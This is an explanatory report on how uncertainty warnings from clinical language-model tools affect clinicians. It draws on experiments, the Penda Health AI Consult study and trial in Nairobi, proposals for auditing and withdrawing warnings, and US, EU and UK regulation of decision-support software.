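Clinicians may not want warnings expressed as percentages. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with language models and discussed different screen designs with them. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language and screens that required extra clicks to see details. When they used a chatbot freely, they tended to look for one detail that confirmed their view and then move on, so they could easily miss a warning at the end of a long answer.

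The same clinicians found it easier to criticise reasoning laid out as a diagram. This seems to conflict with the drop in checking among Villavicencio and colleagues' participants, although a reader could examine a diagram more critically and still check fewer outside sources. Preferences are also a poor guide to performance. In the income experiment, participants benefited from the kind of percentage that Rahdari and colleagues' clinicians disliked.

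Small changes in wording can affect how much people rely on wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced this reliance more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. They also cite evidence that an ordered visual scale can help people judge when to use a model. None of the main experiments here varied colour alone or tested a range such as "four to eight weeks".

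Clinicians who see a warning only after reaching a decision have made that decision independently, but they may be less willing to change it. Lester and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which veterinary radiologists trusted AI advice less, and agreed with it less often, when they saw it after making their own assessment. This happened whether or not the advice was right. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study also answered before seeing the advice, but the study had no group that saw it earlier, so the order may not explain their reluctance to change their answers.

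In another experiment that Lester and colleagues cite, advice improved decisions whether it came before or after people's own answers. People learned from the AI only when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. A warning about a prescription has to come after the clinician's decision, but it should appear before the patient leaves for the pharmacy, as Korom and colleagues learned in Nairobi.

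### Reasons for doubt about a diagnosis

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfiDx, a set of language models that compare a patient's notes with formal diagnostic criteria and explain which criteria are unmet. In one case, the notes suggested acute liver failure, but the criterion "no prior history of cirrhosis" was unmet, and ConfiDx reported that a sudden worsening of cirrhosis was also possible. The doubt is about the patient's diagnosis, but the explanation is specific enough for a doctor to look up the missing fact.

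The researchers tested the version of ConfiDx based on Llama 3.1 70B with two small groups of specialists and 200 notes. The specialists first gave their own diagnoses, which the software passed to ConfiDx. They then saw its output and made a final decision. The paper gives detailed results for one group, in which two doctors improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertain cases and by 26.3% at explaining the uncertainty. Their diagnostic accuracy did not improve substantially. Reading the notes a second time may account for part of the gains.

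ConfiDx's disagreement with the doctors would have made a good warning. The two doctors' initial diagnoses were right in 162 cases and wrong in 38. ConfiDx disagreed with 28 of the wrong diagnoses and 14 of the right ones, which gives a sensitivity of 74%, a specificity of 91% and a positive predictive value of 67%. The sepsis alerts described earlier were correct far less often.

Accuracy barely moved, perhaps because the doctors dismissed correct objections or because ConfiDx proposed another wrong diagnosis in many of those 28 cases. A warning can correctly flag a wrong diagnosis without identifying the right one, so suggesting a test may help more than suggesting another disease. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the two.

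### Which experiments involved clinicians and language models

| Experiment | Participants | Source of advice | Displayed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors | GPT-4o, a language model | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | 105 physicians | Simulated patient labels | No |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Simulated image advice | Yes, but at random |
| Lester and colleagues | 30 pharmacists | Image classifier | Yes |
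| Behzad and colleagues | 272 members of the public | Random forest | Yes |
| Kim, Ryan and colleagues | 420 physicians | Imaginary tool | No |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 192 members of the public | GPT-4o-mini, a language model | Yes |
| Rahdari and colleagues | 12 clinicians | Language models | In screen designs, for comment |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two small groups of specialists | ConfiDx, a language model | Yes, about the diagnosis |

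Only Zhou and colleagues measured how clinicians' decisions changed when a language model displayed uncertainty, and their detailed results come from two doctors. No experiment in the table tested whether clinicians find more errors in a generated summary when software marks the doubtful claims. The language models are also old, and newer ones may write more persuasively, which could make people more or less willing to heed a warning.

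### Why a display can fail in both directions

Flagging some statements changes how people read the others. If the software flags three claims in a summary, the doctor may reasonably assume that the rest passed its check and read it less carefully. The doctor is then more likely to believe an error the software missed than if the summary had no flags.

The size of this effect determines how good the signal has to be. Let s be the share of errors that the software marks. Suppose people catch a share a of the marked errors and b of the unmarked ones, and would catch a share c if the software never marked anything. The marks help people catch more errors only if

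sa + (1 − s)b > c, or s > (c − b) / (a − b)

Lyell and colleagues' experiment with medical students gives rough values of 0.92 for a, 0.22 for b and 0.51 for c. The system would therefore have to flag at least 0.29/0.70, or 41%, of dangerous orders to be better than having no alerts. If it flagged 80%, the students would catch 78% of the dangers. If it flagged only 30%, they would catch 43%, fewer than they would without alerts. The value of b may be too low, because the system also flagged a safe drug in those cases, which may have distracted the students.

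A warning on correct text can lead clinicians to reject it. The students often left out the safe drug when the system wrongly flagged it. Pharmacists working alone rejected about 5% of correct fills. When the classifier wrongly advised rejection, they rejected 19% of them without the uncertainty graph and 14% with it. In a discharge summary, the equivalent mistake would be deleting a true allergy because the software could not find it in the notes.

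A bright red mark may lead more doctors to correct the marked errors, but it may also lead them to delete more true statements and to trust the unmarked text more. A study that counts only the marked errors people corrected will favour the more alarming design, so a fair comparison needs both correct and incorrect statements, each with and without a mark.

### A poor warning rewritten

Suppose the software shows this banner above Mrs Lee's discharge summary:

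> AI-generated content. Confidence: 72%. May contain errors. Please review carefully.

The doctor cannot tell which statement is doubtful or where to check it. In a better version, the software underlines "with a chest X-ray booked in six weeks" and shows this note beside it:

> **X-ray appointment not found** in this admission's notes or orders. It may still exist. Check the appointment system before signing.
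>
> [Open appointments] [Keep] [Remove]

Below the summary is one more line:

> The other statements match the notes searched. This check does not look for missing information.

Some of the changes have experimental support, but several are guesses.

| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| Remove the general reminder | Indirect evidence. Overall accuracy did not significantly help Behzad and colleagues' participants, and extra information about a tool had no significant effect on physicians' opinions. However, Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclaimers reduced excessive trust. |
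| Replace "72%" with what the check found | Evidence about preferences only. Rahdari and colleagues' clinicians disliked probabilities, but a percentage for each case improved the public's judgements of income. |
| Mark one claim instead of the page | A guess. Marks on whole answers and single words did not improve accuracy, and nobody tested marks on unsupported claims. |
| Give the reason | Limited evidence. Two doctors explained uncertainty better with ConfiDx but did not make substantially better diagnoses. |
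| Add "It may still exist" and a button to keep the text | A guess, prompted by the correct fills that pharmacists rejected on bad advice. |
| Name the next step and link to it | A guess, although Rahdari and colleagues' clinicians did prefer to have everything on one screen. |
| Show the note before the doctor signs | Experience in Nairobi, where late warnings were hard to act on. No experiment compared times for a summary. |
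| State what the check covered | A guess, prompted by the students who missed dangers when the system gave no alert. |

The line below the summary is the riskiest change. It should remind the doctor that the summary might omit something, such as the blood thinner that Mrs Lee's doctors stopped. But "The other statements match" could reassure the doctor too much, since they may match an old mistake in the notes. A hospital could test the line with and without its first sentence, using summaries that contain errors the check cannot find.

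## Testing and monitoring warnings in live care

A display that works in an experiment may fail in a clinic, where clinicians have less time to read it. The best-documented live test of language model warnings is of AI Consult, a tool that runs inside the electronic health record at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its alerts flag possible problems with the clinician's decisions rather than with the model's own answers, so the results are weak evidence about low-confidence warnings. All the results come from using GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced.

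### Five stages of testing

A hospital can test a warning in five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The software runs on old records that reviewers have labelled | Does it find errors? |
| Silent running | The software checks current patients, but clinicians don't see the warnings | How many warnings will there be, and will they come in time? |
| Limited release | A small group of clinicians sees the warnings | Do clinicians read them and respond sensibly? |
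| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which clinicians have the warnings | Do decisions or patients' health improve? |
| Continued audit | Reviewers keep checking samples | Do the warnings still work after the model, staff or patients change? |

Few tools reach the fourth stage. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies of clinical language models. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomised trials.

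Penda departed somewhat from this order by running AI Consult silently for half of its clinicians while the other half saw the alerts. This gave it a comparison group but also exposed an ethical problem. Korom and colleagues describe a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate who died after seeing a clinician in the silent group. The software had produced several red alerts about examining the heart and lungs more closely, but nobody saw them. A hospital should keep the silent period short and decide beforehand who will read the most serious alerts the same day, even though acting on them makes the comparison less reliable.

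### The first version and its audits

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess.

A larger audit was less favourable. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, an audit of 99 cases would find none about once in 3,000 times, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. Some errors involved local context. The model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition", and it treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal despite Nairobi's altitude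 of about 1,800 metres.

Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 58% of cases, but they acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their own notes. Some of this gap may come from how the panel counted. In most of the cases with major safety concerns, the model had failed to object to a mistake, for example by endorsing a treatment already in the notes. The panel could therefore count clinicians as adopting harmful advice when they had changed nothing, while acting on useful advice required a correction.

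Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits. Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background and introduced the new version in January 2025.

### Triggers, colours and thresholds

The software now sends the notes to the model, without the patient's name, whenever the clinician finishes typing in a key field and moves on. The key fields are the main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis and medications. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

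| Colour | Meaning | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

Yellow alerts can also matter. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The clinician finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time.

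Penda set AI Consult's alert thresholds by putting examples of red, yellow and green responses in the prompt, rather than using a numerical cut-off. It used the examples to instruct the model to give a red alert for missing vital signs, because a clinician needs those to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early tests the model also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take.

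Clinicians can easily read and change thresholds that are set by examples in the prompt. However, nobody can calculate how many alerts a new example will add, so each change to the prompt needs to be tested on records of past visits.

Testing also revealed a loop of repeating pop-ups. A clinician might be typing notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier field. The software treated acknowledging the alert as leaving the notes, so it sent the unfinished notes to the model, which could produce another red alert. Engineers fixed this by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer sent the notes to the model.

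The first design showed nothing when the model found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, until the green tick solved this. After release, many simultaneous requests slowed the system so much that advice came too late. Penda discovered this by watching clinicians at work and rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

### The 2025 study of 39,849 visits

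From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After excluding visits shared between the two groups, Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. The headline total of 39,849 visits is slightly larger than the sum of these two figures. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

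Penda mainly measured the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response in at least one category was red. At first this share was 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then asked respected colleagues to explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rates compared with others'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

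Coaching may explain only part of the drop, because Penda was also making the alerts faster and more reliable. Among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, the rate worsened again towards the end.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult (about 29% of visits, compared with 35% without it), and treatment errors were 13% less common (about 49%, compared with 57%). During February, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance.

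The improvement came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35%, but hardly changed in the group without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red response, which would lower the rate without changing the care.

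### Errors behind each final colour

Korom and colleagues then checked whether the model's final colour matched the physicians' ratings. The table shows the share of visits with an error in each category, with both groups of clinicians combined.

| Category | Final red | Final yellow | Final green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
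| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours ranked errors correctly for history, diagnosis and treatment, but were useless for investigations. The true differences between colours may be larger, because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

A green tick was weak reassurance, since one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans that ended green still contained an error. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, only about 300 of roughly 3,000 rated diagnoses ended red. Those visits contained about a sixth of the remaining diagnostic errors, so an audit of red alerts alone would have missed most of these errors.

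### The randomised trial

Fewer errors in the notes may not mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have three years' training and provide most of the care.

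The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is that AI Consult reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ranges from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

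The raw percentages and the odds ratio point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that AI Consult would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to co-author Bilal Mateen, as reported by NPR. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions get better on their own, so even a real improvement in decisions may hardly change outcomes.

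The notes did improve. Six family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they strongly approved of the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. More specific measures showed no gain. For example, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever in the AI group and 79% in the control group, and correct antibiotic use was no more common with the tool.

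The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and attributed none of them to AI Consult. This suggests that the tool does not often cause serious harm, but a trial of this size could easily miss rare harms. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, so they may have given the alerts less attention.

### Two ways to judge a red alert

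The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs with red alerts. They judged 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, for a total of 91.8%. Another 42 (4.2%) were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. These results don't contradict the 2025 study, in which only 46.2% of final reds for diagnosis came with a diagnostic error, because the physicians here rated whether the outputs were safe and appropriate.

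| | 91.8% | 46.2% |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judged | The model's advice | The clinician's final diagnosis |
| Whether they saw the advice | Yes | No |
| Which reds counted | A set of 1,000 outputs with red alerts | Only visits in which the last response about the diagnosis was red |

A red alert for a missing temperature can be appropriate even when the clinician's diagnosis is correct. If a red alert leads the clinician to correct a wrong diagnosis and the model's next response is green, a count of visits that end with a red alert leaves out that success. The same count includes visits where the clinician ignored a red alert for a good reason.

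So neither figure is the alert's positive predictive value. To measure that, reviewers would have to read the notes as they stood when the alert appeared, without seeing the alert, and decide whether the notes contained a serious error.

The trial also recorded how clinicians responded. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Clinicians therefore heeded the advice in about 20% or 77% of cases, depending on whether partial compliance counts. The physicians judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. At least 289 of those 716 responses must have been partial, because clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases. An audit should record whether the clinician fixed the dangerous part of the problem, since "partly followed" could mean correcting the dose or only adding a sentence to the notes.

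### Physicians who examined the same patients

Both AI Consult studies relied heavily on doctors who judged written notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested that method with 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model that the paper does not name, and revised the plan. The feedback did not affect the patient's care. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the draft and revised plans without being told which was which.

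After receiving the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported that the model helped them give better care in 95% of cases. However, the physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original treatment plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out needed medications slightly less often but included unhelpful tests more often.

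Academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 of these patients. The researchers had selected them because the physicians saw serious harm in the original plan or a large change after the feedback. The academic doctors found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

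Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have better understood the long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have known that the extra treatment was unlikely to work. Laboratory tests gave little support to the more favourable view. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. The feedback also led them to skip some unnecessary malaria tests.

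The Nigerian system gave feedback on every patient, rather than issuing alerts as AI Consult did. It suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, with no colours to show which mattered most. Health workers followed 34% of the suggestions and were poor at choosing the useful ones. Of the suggestions they followed, 58% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all suggestions.

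These results show that reviewers of written notes can see an improvement that a doctor who examined the patient does not. A hospital should therefore check some warnings against test results, follow-up calls or a second examination. The results do not prove that AI Consult's benefits are not real, because the tools, staff and patients differed.

### Audits of flagged and unflagged outputs

The simplest thing to count after release is how often clinicians clear an alert. Penda's data system let managers see the notes, alerts and final records for more than 8,000 model calls a day, and the left-in-red rate summarised them in one number. Like an override rate, it does not show whether the alerts are right. It would also fall if clinicians learned which phrases clear an alert.

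An audit needs random samples of both flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose the software checks 30,000 outputs a month and flags 3,000. Reviewers find a serious error in 60 of the 100 flagged outputs they sample and in 6 of the 200 unflagged ones.

| | Outputs | Error rate in sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 60% | 1,800 |
| Unflagged | 27,000 | 3% | 810 |

The positive predictive value is about 60%, and the software catches about 1,800 of 2,610 errors, or 69%. The 69% is very uncertain because it relies on a sample of 200 unflagged outputs with only 6 errors. The true error rate among unflagged outputs could be from 1.1% to 6.4%, so the software might catch between 51% and 86% of errors. Reviewing 800 unflagged outputs would narrow that range to about 60% to 78% if the error rate stayed at 3%. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on outputs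 without a warning.

Reviewers should not know which outputs the software flagged, and some reviewers should come from outside the team that runs it. They need the notes as they were at the time of the check as well as the final version, because once clinicians act on warnings, the final notes no longer show the text the software checked.

The hospital also has to record whether each warning reached the screen. Early in the rollout described in the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced red alerts that recommended oxygen, but the software did not always display alerts reliably and did not yet log acknowledgements, so investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

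Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend recording the software version, the input, the output, the clinician's response and what happened to the patient for each incident. They also ask for the number of patients exposed, because ten incidents in 1,000 visits is a higher rate than ten in 100,000.

### Recalibration after a model update

A warning can become less reliable even if nobody changes the model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value declined over time. Language models add another risk because suppliers replace them often. According to OpenAI, AI Consult ran on the August 2024 release of GPT-4o in the 2025 study. In the trial, it ran on what the trial report calls the May 2025 release.

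Penda designed AI Consult so that another model could easily take GPT-4o's place. The prompt can stay the same, but a new model may interpret its examples of red and yellow differently. Before switching, the hospital can run both versions on the same stored visits. Suppose it uses 1,000 visits and gets these results:

| | New version red | New version not red |
|---|---|---|
| Old version red | 70 | 30 |
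| Old version not red | 90 | 810 |

Red alerts would rise from 100 to 160. To judge whether the extra alerts are worthwhile, reviewers start with the 120 visits on which the versions disagree. If 15 of the 90 new alerts and 12 of the 30 lost ones point to real errors, the new version finds three more errors but also gives 57 more false alarms. The hospital would probably want to tighten the examples in the prompt and repeat the test. Reviewers should also sample the 810 visits that neither version flagged, because both may miss the same errors.

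If a warning is based on a numerical confidence score, the hospital should refit the correction on newly labelled local answers and then reset the cut-off. In either case, the hospital should run the new version silently beside the old one for a week or two before clinicians see it. The contract with the supplier should fix the model version and guarantee enough notice of any change for the hospital to do this work.

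### Rules for withdrawing a warning

A hospital should write its withdrawal rules before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list events that should lead to restriction, a return to the previous version or withdrawal. They give no numerical limits, because the acceptable rates depend on the setting, and nobody has yet tested whether their scheme reduces harm. A hospital could start with rules like these:

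| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A warning may have contributed to serious harm | Switch off that type of warning the same day and investigate |
| Warnings arrive late or do not appear | Show "not checked" until engineers fix the fault |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the old version, or run silently until the tests are complete |
| Missed errors exceed the agreed limit | Remove any "no concerns" message and retest |
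| Too few warnings are correct to justify the interruptions | Move that type of warning to a passive display or retire it |

The last rule can use the threshold formula. In the earlier example, where clinicians heeded one in five correct warnings, the threshold was 9%. Suppose reviewers find that 3 of 100 sampled warnings are correct. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, entirely below 9%, so the hospital should stop interrupting clinicians with that warning. If 6 of 100 are correct, the interval extends to about 13%, so the hospital should review more cases before deciding.

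Withdrawing one type of warning is usually better than withdrawing the whole tool. A hospital can switch off alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children without affecting alerts about dangerous doses, provided the software labels each alert by subject. The hospital must tell clinicians what it has switched off, because someone who has used AI Consult for a year may take the absence of a red alert as a sign that the prescription is safe.

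## Meeting regulators' expectations

A hospital can set its own rules for withdrawing a warning, but the law determines whether the software is a medical device and what its developer must disclose. None of the regimes below requires a confidence score for each answer. The disclosures they call for mostly concern a tool's general performance and limits, and much of the detail is non-binding advice.

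| Regime | Legal force | For each answer | For the tool in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Binding | A basis that clinicians can review, if the software is to stay exempt | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, if it is a device |
| US guidance on decision support, January 2026 | Advice | Missing or unexpected patient data | Purpose, inputs, development and test results |
| US certification rules for health records | Binding on certified products until 28 December 2026 | Nothing about uncertainty | 31 facts about each predictive tool |
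| EU medical device law | Binding | No confidence score | Performance, limits and remaining risks |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties for medical devices from August 2028 | Output that users can interpret | Accuracy figures and known limits |
| UK and World Health Organization guidance | Advice | No confidence score | Performance by group and known limits |

### The US exemption for decision support

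The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, Congress exempted certain decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
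2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets these criteria, which are set by law. The interpretation is advisory, so developers may meet the criteria in other ways. The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

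A language model can qualify if it reads a radiologist's written report, but not if it reads the X-ray itself. A single potassium result counts as medical information, while continuous glucose readings count as a pattern.

The FDA also expects medical information to come from well-understood and accepted sources, and it treats software as a device if the software bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can verify. A model that answers from its training data alone may not meet this expectation, because its developer can't show where a particular claim came from. A model that quotes a named guideline is more likely to meet it.

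Software that advises patients instead of professionals does not qualify for the exemption, however clearly it states its doubts.

How the FDA regulates AI-written summaries is less certain. Its examples of exempt functions include patient summaries such as discharge papers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has also described some documentation software as administrative support, but has not clarified its view of the full range of these tools. A check that flags unsupported claims in a discharge summary is probably outside device regulation, but its developer should not assume so.

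### Single recommendations

The FDA interprets the law as exempting software that offers options, such as a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, but not software that gives a specific directive.

The 2026 guidance makes an exception where only one option is clinically appropriate. If the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. Because this is an enforcement policy, the software has less protection than if it met all four criteria, and the agency could change the policy without a new law. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

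### Independent review and unknown facts about the patient

To support independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the data it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each output, the agency also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient and any "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

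One of its examples is software that suggests treatments for kidney failure. The output shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and whether any expected data was missing from the record. In another example, software that uses the daily step counts of a patient with lung disease reports how many days had no data.

The FDA's recommendations cover unknowns in the patient's data, such as "Kidney function not recorded." A warning about the model's uncertainty in its own answer, such as "The model gave three different doses," would also be useful to a doctor, but the recommendations don't include it.

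A percentage alone would not satisfy the FDA either. Its guidance describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The developer discloses the software's purpose, users and overall performance, but the FDA still considers it a device because doctors cannot see which facts it used or which ones most influenced the recommendation. Adding "72% confident" would not give doctors that information.

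Covington highlights the FDA's new emphasis on usability, which includes putting the details most relevant to the decision first and avoiding information overload. A warning that gives a short reason and links to the evidence would fit that advice.

In its guidance, the FDA also considers automation bias stronger in urgent situations, where clinicians have little time to weigh other information. It therefore concludes that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent review criterion.

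### A doubt marker on a drug suggestion

Suppose a language model reads the clinic notes of a man with mild pneumonia and suggests amoxicillin. Next to the suggestion, the software shows this marker:

> **Check before prescribing.** Kidney function is not recorded. Seven of ten answers chose amoxicillin and three chose doxycycline.

The software reads the written X-ray report and a published guideline, so it can meet the criteria on inputs. Whether it meets the criterion on recommendations depends on how it presents the drug. In a similar example from the FDA, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for that software as long as only one option is appropriate.

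Here, the marker weakens that claim because three of the ten answers named another drug. Repeated answers can differ because the model is wrong, so the split does not prove that doxycycline is suitable. But US guidelines accept either drug for many otherwise healthy outpatients. If both suit this patient, the developer should show both to avoid relying on the exception.

The note about kidney function helps with independent review because it shows the doctor what information the software lacked. The doctor also needs to see the guideline and the facts that the software matched to it. If the same software chose antibiotics for a patient in septic shock, the decision would be urgent, so the software would be a medical device.

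The clinic version therefore probably falls outside device regulation. If so, device law does not require the developer to show that marked suggestions are wrong more often than unmarked ones, and a marker that appeared at random could look just as helpful as one that tracked errors.

The same approach works for alerts about a clinician's own decision. The FDA's list of exempt functions includes alerts about drug allergies, drug interactions and duplicate tests, and an alert that a prescribed antibiotic is unnecessary resembles these. If AI Consult were used in the United States, its red alerts recommending oxygen for an infant would be much harder to exempt, because the clinician would need to act at once.

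### An urgent deterioration alert

Suppose a language model reads a ward patient's nursing notes and hourly oxygen and heart rate readings, then alerts the nurse that the patient may be deteriorating. The FDA's guidance describes almost exactly this function and classifies it as a device, because hourly readings form a pattern, the alert is a specific output, and the nurse has too little time to review the basis for the alert.

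The software would still be a device without the hourly readings, because the FDA also classifies software as a device if it uses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, and raises an alert. Adding "60% confident, no temperature since noon" might help the nurse, but it would not change the classification, because the decision would still be urgent.

A tool may still be a device if its developer makes it less urgent by turning the alert into a daily watch list. In one example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that estimates the risk of future heart problems, but regulates the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. However, the agency also classifies software as a device if it uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure.

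Developers of software that counts as a device usually have to get FDA authorisation before selling it and report serious harm afterwards. The most relevant advice on what to submit is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the draft as 67 pages on managing such devices throughout their life, including their user interface, risks and data. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft covers maintenance after release as well as the application to market the device.

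The FDA has not finalised this draft guidance. The final version is on the B-list of its device guidance agenda, which is for documents the agency intends to publish as resources permit. Developers can use the draft to prepare, but it is not binding and may change.

### US transparency rules for health records

A separate set of rules covers electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for developers. But hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so most large suppliers have little choice but to certify their products.

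Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who built and funded the tool, its training data, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks. According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, language models will probably count as predictive tools if the record supplier provides them and clinicians use them to make decisions.

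These attributes describe the tool as a whole, so a hospital could learn from them how often a sepsis model was right in testing, but not how uncertain a particular alert is.

ONC is now removing these requirements. It proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, in December 2025 and published the final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. The main provisions take effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Department of Health and Human Services*. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the predictive source attributes, the federal requirement to manage the tools' risks and the duty to keep both up to date.

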